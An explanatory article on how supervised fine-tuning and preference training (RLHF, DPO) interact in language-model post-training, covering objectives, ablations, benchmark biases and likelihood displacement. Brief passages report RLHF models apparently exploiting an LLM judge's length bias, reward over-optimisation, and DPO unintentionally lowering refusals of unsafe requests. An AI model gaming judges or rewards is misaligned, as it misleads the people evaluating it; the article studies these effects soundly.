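# How supervised fine-tuning and preference training interact in LLM post-training

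## The two training stages and how their effects are measured

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. This phase, called pretraining, produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

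Post-training usually has at least two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of supplied example responses. Preference training uses judgments about which of several responses is better. Developers normally run SFT first, but this practice does not establish whether preference training needs SFT or whether SFT is only a warm-up. Experiments can test both questions, but they require care about what each stage does and what the scores measure.

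### One prompt through the pipeline

The base model GPT-3 continues a request as if it were text on a random web page, Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, he said, it might respond with the theory of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a real sample of the same behaviour. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments instead of a story, none of them about a frog.

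For SFT, a person or a stronger model writes the kind of answer the developers want for each of thousands of prompts. For a prompt about the Moon landing, a labeler might write that some astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked around, picked up rocks and came home. Training then makes each answer more probable after its prompt.

A preference pair is made from two responses. Suppose the SFT model, sampled twice, gives one answer about astronauts bouncing as they walked because things weigh less on the Moon, and another about the Apollo 11 lunar module's descent to the Sea of Tranquility. Both are accurate. A labeler with a six-year-old in mind picks the first, which becomes the chosen response, and the second becomes the rejected response. The labeler writes neither answer, and the pair records only which one is better, not how good either is. The pair is on-policy data because the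 model being trained produced both answers, at least until training changes the model. Responses from any other source are off-policy.

### What each stage optimises

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, write the SFT loss like this:

L_SFT(π) = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the example response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model π gives to the whole response. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. E is the average over the dataset. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training acts mostly on tokens the model rated as unlikely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes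 this as imitation of an expert. Its known weakness is that the model is never trained on its own mistakes, so one early error can lead to others. The formula also has no term for bad responses.

Preference training supplies that missing half. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives any response a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

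probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The symbols y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Disagreement among labelers limits how well this can work. The labelers Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

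The language model then generates its own responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of π_ref, the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it has seen, and because the language model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

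Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), pursues the same aim without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. For any given reward, there is an exact formula for the model that maximises the expression above. Turned round, it gives the reward in terms of the model: β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra quantity cancels. What remains is a loss on the preference pairs themselves:

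L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ) ]

Each fraction is the factor by which a response's probability has changed since training began. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss for every pair is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. An update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, giving the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Both fractions depend on the reference model, which is one reason the starting point matters.

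The sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard through InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 in 2022. They took the method from earlier work on summarisation and writing style and applied it to a wide range of instructions, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This interpretation still shapes the debate. DPO followed in 2023 and made the preference stage much simpler to run.

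Many current pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers this method alongside SFT and preference methods in its survey of multi-stage systems. The method is not preference training, because the reward doesn't come from comparing the quality of responses, whether by a person or a model. The literature often blurs this distinction. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, group training on learned preference rewards and training on rule-based rewards together as reinforcement learning, so a finding about "SFT versus RL" may have nothing to do with preferences.

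### Necessary, sufficient, or more than the sum

The claim that preference training "needs" SFT can mean that SFT is necessary, so the pipeline no longer reaches its result without it. People also confuse necessity with sufficiency, which means that one stage alone would reach that result, or with interaction, which means that the two stages together add more than the sum of their separate gains.

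An ablation, an experiment that removes or alters one part of a method, can settle all of these if it covers every combination. Two stages make four models. The scores here are invented, and stand for the percentage of problems solved:

| | Without preference training | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| **Without SFT** | 10 | 15 |
| **With SFT** | 30 | 50 |

Removing SFT from the full pipeline lowers the score from 50 to 15, and removing preference training lowers it to 30. Both stages are therefore necessary for a score of 50, and neither is sufficient. Necessity and sufficiency depend on the target score, which papers do not always state. For a target of 25, SFT alone would be sufficient. SFT alone adds 20 points to the base model's score of 10, and preference training alone adds 5. If these gains simply added up, the full pipeline would score 35, so the remaining 15 points come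 from combining the two stages.

If the 15 in the table were 30, each stage alone would add 20 points and both together would add 40. Both stages would still be needed to reach 50, but they would not interact. A large drop after removing SFT is therefore not evidence that the stages help each other. If each stage alone instead reached 45 and both together reached 50, the stages would mostly duplicate each other, and a developer could drop either one and lose only 5 points.

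Many well-known comparisons omit one combination of the two stages. Ouyang and colleagues mainly compare GPT-3, the SFT model, and the SFT model after reinforcement learning. This comparison can show what preference training adds to SFT, but not whether SFT was necessary, because no model went straight from pretraining to preference training.

The measured interaction depends on the scale used. If each stage multiplied the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, regardless of the other stage, the single-stage scores in the table would imply a full-pipeline score of about 40. That alone would account for roughly a third of the 15-point surplus. The full pipeline has also trained on more data than the models it is compared with. Raghavendra and colleagues address this by fixing the total number of examples and varying the share used for SFT. They separately test what happens with no SFT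 at all. The best share for SFT may be small even if omitting it entirely gives poor results, a failure they call the cold-start problem.

### What the benchmarks measure

Scores in this literature come mostly from tests with one right answer or from tests in which another model acts as judge.

GSM8K is a right-answer test of 8,500 grade-school math problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). A typical problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and 16 people share them equally. MATH is a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With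 the MATH Dataset*). Models at the time solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the MATH problems. Many later papers use MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems.

Both tests score only the final answer, so a lucky answer from bad reasoning gets full credit. The MATH scorer also requires the answer to be inside a particular formatting command, so a model that solves the problem but omits the command gets no credit. A training stage that teaches only the format can therefore raise the score without improving the model's mathematical ability, which tends to make SFT look more effective than it is.

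Some of the questions are also faulty. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of theirs were broken, but *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at about 5%. That matched the total error rate of the best models at the time, although some of the models' remaining errors were real mistakes. A benchmark in this state is saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the top models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit MATH-500. Saturation is less of a problem for ablations on small models, because their scores can still vary.

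Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is the more serious problem for ablations. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a test in which a model is given only part of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, scored 58% on truncated MATH-500 problems and zero on truncated problems from AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the same model's sudden gains on MATH-500 under reinforcement learning mainly to contamination. A training stage can therefore raise the score as much by drawing out memorized answers as by teaching a method.

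Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so researchers use a model to judge the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts filtered from 200,000 that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The judge compares each answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped, because an answer's position tends to affect the judgement.

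Judges also favour longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the same model to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then recompute the win rate with the length difference set to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions, and it tracks the Chatbot Arena ranking more closely than the raw win rate does. Length instructions alone still moved it from 23% to 29% in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). A gap of a few points between two training recipes may therefore reflect only a difference in answer length.

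Li and colleagues also found that asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5, but the gain disappeared once they controlled for length and formatting. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower. Combining the verdicts of two different judges reduced this bias. The prompts are all in English and lean towards technical subjects. Each allows only one exchange, so Arena-Hard provides little evidence about how models perform in long conversations.

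These biases affect the two stages unequally. When Dubois and colleagues applied length control to the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the models that dropped the most places were open ones that had gone through RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. An uncorrected win rate is therefore likely to overstate what preference training contributes, and the risk is greater when a model similar to the judge also supplied the training preferences.

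## Why preference training depends on the model it starts from

RLHF and DPO both measure change against a reference model, which is normally the SFT model. The best model under their objective can be very far from the reference model, so there is little mathematical reason to think that a weak reference model limits what preference training can achieve. The case for SFT depends instead on whether it helps a real training run get closer to that best model.

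### The best model under the penalty

The RLHF objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF and post-training, solves it line by line. KL divergence is itself an average, over the model's own responses, of log(π / π_ref). Both terms therefore fit inside one average, and the task is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

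Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the task is now to minimise

E[ log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ) ]

The denominator is the reference model's probability of a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. These products do not add up to 1 over all possible responses, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), makes them so:

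π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions match, so the best model is π*. This is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

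DPO follows from solving this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two rewards in a preference pair, which leaves the DPO loss. The method needs this cancellation because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward with any reference model, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. A poor reference model therefore does not stop DPO from representing the right preferences.

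### Starting from 1% and from 50%

Suppose each response to a prompt is either good or bad, and the good ones have a reward 1 point higher. Under the formula, the odds of a good response (its probability divided by that of a bad one) rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

| Good responses from the reference model | Best model at β = 0.5 | Best model at β = 0.1 |
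|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.5, the result depends almost entirely on the starting point, and a reference model must start with about 12% good responses to end at even odds. At β = 0.1, the difference between starting at 1% and at 50% almost disappears. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the odds of a good response would rise by a factor of about 10⁴³.

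So in the range developers use, the formula rules out only responses with a probability of zero. Strictly speaking, there are none, because the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities never returns exactly zero. If preference training needs SFT in practice, the reason must be finite data, limited sampling or limited training.

Lowering β can help make up for a poor start, but it also amplifies whatever the reward model rates highly, including its mistakes. For example, the 50% case could also include a rare kind of nonsense that has a reference probability of 0.01% and that the reward model wrongly scores 1 point above the good responses. The best model would then produce this nonsense about 0.1% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 80% of the time at β = 0.1. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. A developer who starts from a better model can reduce this risk by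 using a larger β.

### Why a rare response stays rare

The formula assumes that the reward of every response is known, but in training, rewards must be estimated from the responses in the data. If the model writes both responses in each pair, a pair helps distinguish good responses from bad ones only when it contains one of each. If 50% of the model's responses are good, about 5,000 out of 10,000 pairs will contain one of each. At 1%, about 200 will, and at 0.01%, about two. With a reward gap of 1, labelers would also pick the bad response in 27% of these pairs, so with two pairs there is a nearly even chance that at least one label favors the bad response.

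In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on a response's starting probability. They chose one exact film quotation, about life being like a box of chocolates, and used SFT to raise its probability in one copy of each model and suppress it in another. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding a response only when it contained the quotation. The table gives the quotation's probability before and after reinforcement learning.

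| Model | Without SFT | With SFT on the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

Every suppressed copy stayed at zero. Three of the four models needed SFT to learn the quotation reliably. Qwen2-7B learned it almost perfectly without SFT, but only after about 40 steps of no progress. A shorter run might have stopped during those steps, which would have made SFT look necessary for Qwen2-7B too.

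No single starting success rate separates the two cases. On one problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a 3.9% success rate, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B's on the quotation, but reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised it only to 10.2%. SFT on the solution raised the starting rate to 26.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.9%.

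Clay and colleagues also got the copy without SFT to 92.2% on the same problem by giving partial credit for five intermediate results. These experiments used single tasks with checkable answers, so they show how the mechanism works but give little evidence of how often it matters in a chatbot. Preference training could have an advantage because a reward model scores every response, so a model that produces only bad ones still gets feedback. That feedback helps only if favoring the better of the bad responses moves the model toward good ones. Someone comparing two wrong solutions may prefer the clearer one, which teaches the model to be clear rather than correct.

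Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how the number of reward checks needed in training depends on the starting model. They studied a simplified setting in which training adjusts only the model's final layer and each prompt has exactly one correct response. The number of reward checks grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability of the correct response under the model that generates the training responses. Starting at 1% instead of 50% therefore requires 50 times as many checks. If the model does no better than random guessing, α shrinks exponentially with response length. A 100-token response with only two options for each token has about one chance in 10³⁰ of being right. If the reward is checked after every token, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the length. This matches the effect of partial credit in the experiment.

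"Coverage" is how much probability a model gives to good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that coverage by the starting model is necessary for efficient exploration, and describes it as a form of hidden knowledge. A model can have this knowledge and still score badly. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recounts evidence that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but that the base models often catch up when both get many.

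This suggests that SFT's job is to make good responses common enough for the next stage to find, which is a different goal from minimizing SFT loss. *TailSFT* (2026) therefore changes the SFT objective by filtering training examples with a rule that adapts during training, and it reports better results after later reinforcement learning. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call this job "effective support expansion" and distinguish it from "policy reshaping", which improves behaviour the model can already reach. They say SFT can do either, depending on the data, while offline preference training mostly does reshaping.

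Limited training is another obstacle, unrelated to sampling, and a model that starts closer to the best one has less distance to cover. To reach the best model in the two-kinds example, DPO must raise the log odds by 1/β, which is 2 at β = 0.5 but 100 at β = 0.01. Developers often stop after one pass through the data, well short of an increase as large as 100. When each pair has only one label, the data also don't specify how large the increase should be. The chosen response wins its only comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move further apart, and the learning rate and number of updates may affect where the model stops more than β does.

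### Fresh samples and fixed datasets

On-policy training can use only the responses the model produces, so it is a serious problem at the start if good responses are rare. The problem shrinks as they become more common. If a first round raises the share of good responses from 1% to 7%, the share of pairs with one good and one bad response rises from 2% to 13%, and the model learns much faster in the second round.

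Kim and colleagues turned this into a theorem about DPO. They compared a dataset sampled once from the starting model with one sampled afresh after each update. Let C measure how badly the starting model covers the ideal model's responses, ε be the error the developer will accept, and R be a bound on the ideal model's distance from the starting model. The fixed dataset needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², while fresh sampling needs a number proportional to the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε). With C = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and R = 10, and ignoring constants, the fixed dataset needs a million comparisons and fresh sampling needs about 46,000.

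Both methods still need roughly C comparisons before they learn much, so fresh sampling makes far better use of a decent starting model but does not replace one. The proof assumes a simplified model class and labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly. In the paper's experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO also beat off-policy DPO.

Off-policy data can avoid the sampling problem because the good responses can come from another source. In the theorem, C then depends on the model that produced the data rather than the model being trained. Kim and colleagues also prove that mixing the model's own responses with a carefully designed fixed set removes the dependence on C altogether in two rounds of training. In principle, then, a preference dataset with enough good responses could supply what the model normally gets from SFT.

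A fixed dataset gives no information about responses outside it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can therefore fail badly even when it fits the data almost perfectly. Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference model never gives.

Suppose the reference model gives good and bad responses half the time each, and never gibberish. At β = 0.5, the best model gives 88% good and 12% bad. If another model scales both figures by 0.82, it gives 72% good and 10% bad, and the remaining 18% of probability goes to gibberish. The DPO loss is identical for both models because it depends only on the ratio between good and bad, which hasn't changed. The error on each response, measured as a reward, is 0.1. At β = 0.1, the same reward error would send 63% to gibberish. The problem is undetectable from the preference data because no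 pair contains gibberish.

An on-policy method would soon sample the gibberish, and the KL penalty would then lower its probability. Song and colleagues show that DPO needs a reference model that covers every response, whereas RLHF with a bounded reward needs the reference to cover only models close to it. They point out that the common claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes DPO learns the right reward for every possible response, which no finite dataset guarantees.

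This explanation was tested by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the model. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Both runs used the same preference data, so the gain came from limiting how far the model moved from the reference model on responses outside that data.

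The penalty probably doesn't explain the whole difference between fresh and fixed data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports that online training does better even when both sides use DPO with the same penalty and only the data differ. It also describes tasks where online methods still do better although staying close to the reference model helps little.

The original DPO recipe includes a supervised stage even when no SFT model is available at the start. Public preference datasets often contain responses generated by an SFT model that the developer does not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the chosen responses, which is effectively SFT, and use the result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the model that generated the data.

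### SFT as implicit reward learning

In the explanations so far, SFT helps because it gives preference training a better starting point. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims that SFT already learns the same kind of reward as DPO, and that DPO continues from there.

Wang and colleagues start from a standard aim in imitation learning, which is to make the model's token choices match those of an expert, here whoever wrote the example responses. They add a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. This replaces the reward for randomness used in older versions, because they worry that randomness spread across a whole vocabulary would damage the language the model learned in pretraining.

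A known piece of mathematics splits this problem in two. The outer part searches for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. The inner part finds the best model for each candidate reward under the KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective again, with the solution already derived. Each reward therefore corresponds to a model, and the search over rewards becomes a search over models. The last step is to choose how to measure the mismatch between model and expert. With a measure called total variation, what remains is to maximise the average, over the example responses, of

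β log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − V

where V is the reward expected after the response has ended. Wang and colleagues treat the last two terms as constants. Only log π(y | x) is left, and maximising that is SFT. In this picture SFT and DPO both move through models that are each optimal for some reward. SFT moves towards the demonstrations, and DPO moves along the difference between chosen and rejected responses.

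The derivation assumes that the starting model is already optimal for some initial reward. This is harmless, since any model is optimal for a reward that is the same for all responses when the model itself is the reference. The use of total variation is less secure, because the simple form used in the derivation holds only for rewards between −½ and ½, and nothing in SFT keeps the implicit reward in that range.

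A more basic reservation is that the formula assigns an implicit reward to every model, however it was trained. Having an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that an SFT model has a good one. The account is better read as a way to describe both stages in the same terms than as proof that SFT learns what people prefer.

In the expression above, the reference model appears only as an added constant, so it doesn't affect the updates, and nothing in SFT keeps the model close to the base model. Preference training then uses the SFT model as its reference and measures distance from it, however far it has already moved from the base model. Wang and colleagues propose either lowering the SFT learning rate, so that the model moves less, or replacing total variation with a measure that lets the reference model affect the updates. They tried two such measures, Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger.

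Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were first trained on UltraChat-200K, a set of example conversations, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with β set to 0.01. The Mistral results on AlpacaEval 2 were the strongest. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the raw win rate.

| SFT version (Mistral-7B) | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.7% / 3.6% | 15.6% / 12.5% |
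| Lower learning rate | 6.7% / 3.7% | 21.5% / 16.7% |
| Pearson χ² | 6.2% / 3.4% | 23.1% / 19.0% |
| Squared Hellinger | 6.5% / 3.5% | 23.6% / 20.9% |

The new objectives account for the reported gain of up to 4 points after DPO. Squared Hellinger raised the raw win rate from 16.7% to 20.9%, but with length control the gain is 2.1 points. On Llama, the length-controlled gains are at most 0.7 points, small enough to be noise. Lowering the learning rate added more, almost 6 points on Mistral and 2 on Llama, and requires no new theory. However, the baseline for that comparison is another team's released checkpoints, so the runs may differ in more than the learning rate.

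With SimPO, a preference method whose loss contains no reference model, the lower learning rate also raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 23.5% to 28.5%. The starting model evidently matters even when it isn't the reference. On Mistral, though, the same change cut SimPO's Arena-Hard score from 22.6% to 14.9%. A lower learning rate also changes how closely a model fits its examples, so none of these results isolates the missing penalty as the cause.

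Both new objectives made the model slightly worse on AlpacaEval after SFT alone but better after DPO. The SFT checkpoint with the best score may therefore be the wrong one to use for DPO.

Wang and colleagues also ran DPO from checkpoints saved at different points during SFT. The AlpacaEval score after DPO rose quickly over the first SFT steps, in line with the model's own estimate of expected reward, which had settled by about step 150. They conclude that SFT has brought the implicit reward into a reasonable range by then and that later steps only refine it. At their batch size, 150 steps is about 19,000 examples, roughly a tenth of the dataset.

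## How preference training shifts response probabilities

Starting from a better SFT checkpoint helps DPO, but DPO can then make even the chosen responses less likely. The margin is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, and DPO's loss falls as this margin grows beyond its starting value. The margin can grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls faster.

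| | Log-probability before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −20 | −25 | −5 |
| Rejected response | −22 | −40 | −18 |
| Margin | 2 | 15 | +13 |

At β = 0.1, the loss for this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.241. The training has worked by DPO's measure, even though the drop of 5 in log-probability makes the chosen response about 150 times less likely (e⁵ ≈ 148). The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 5 and the rejected response's had fallen by 8.

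Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose. The amount is tiny here because the chosen response started at about two in a billion, which is normal for one exact wording of an answer. The loss still matters because the same parameters produce every response. An update that makes one answer less likely usually makes its paraphrases less likely too, and other responses become more likely.

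### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment uses prompts that ask a model whether it would make a certain statement and that take a one-token answer. They gave each model one pass of SFT on suitable answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall at any point in training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

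| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that rose include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |

The shift in the first row is harmless, but in the other three, training a model to prefer one answer over a near-synonym made the opposite answer more likely. Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, long responses or the SFT stage. These experiments used a single prompt with one-token answers, so conflicts between examples or tokens can't explain the results. Base models without SFT behaved similarly, so SFT can't be the only cause.

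Razin and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and compares it with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the token's score, or logit. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

In an invented example, each answer is a vector whose first coordinate measures negation and whose second measures emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the negation they share and leaves (−0.2, −1). One step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24, as DPO is meant to do, but it also lowers "No" by 0.2 and raises "Yes" by 0.2.

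The analysis also covers longer responses. Add up the hidden vectors at each token of the chosen response to get h⁺, and do the same for the rejected response to get h⁻. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is then

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

where the first part measures how well the two sums align and the second is the squared length of h⁺. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512. The higher the group's score, the more its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict the fall.

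Displacement made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests after DPO training that was meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. Because the models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data favoured compliance over refusal, so this was not the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

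Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Most of the discarded pairs trained the model to distinguish one refusal from another.

Displacement is often harmless, though. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has a good record on general instruction following, which suggests that the displaced probability often goes to equally good responses. *AIPO* (2024) reports a case where performance improved although the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that displacement is riskier in mathematics, because few responses to a problem are correct, and lists several studies in which DPO worsened mathematics and reasoning.

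### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes the lost probability to softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step against a rejected token lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to the probability that token already has. If the step lowered only the rejected token's logit, the probabilities of all other tokens would instead rise by the same factor.

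Take four possible next tokens and one large step of this kind:

| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

In the step against D, the rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but A gains ten. The rest comes from B and C, which no labeler rejected, a pattern called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland proved that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the most likely other token's probability always rises. The remaining tokens only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is more sharply peaked and when the rejected token is less likely to begin with. In the step against A, B, C, and D all gain.

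This is another reason on-policy data can help. A model's own rejected responses tend to be fairly likely under that model, so training against them resembles the step against A. Rejected responses from another source are more often like D.

To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and scrambled text, all of which eventually fell during DPO. They also summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. That total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data), whereas SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90.

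The top tokens need not form a good response, or even a sentence, because the model predicts each one from a correct prefix. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the model's growing confidence in these tokens explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

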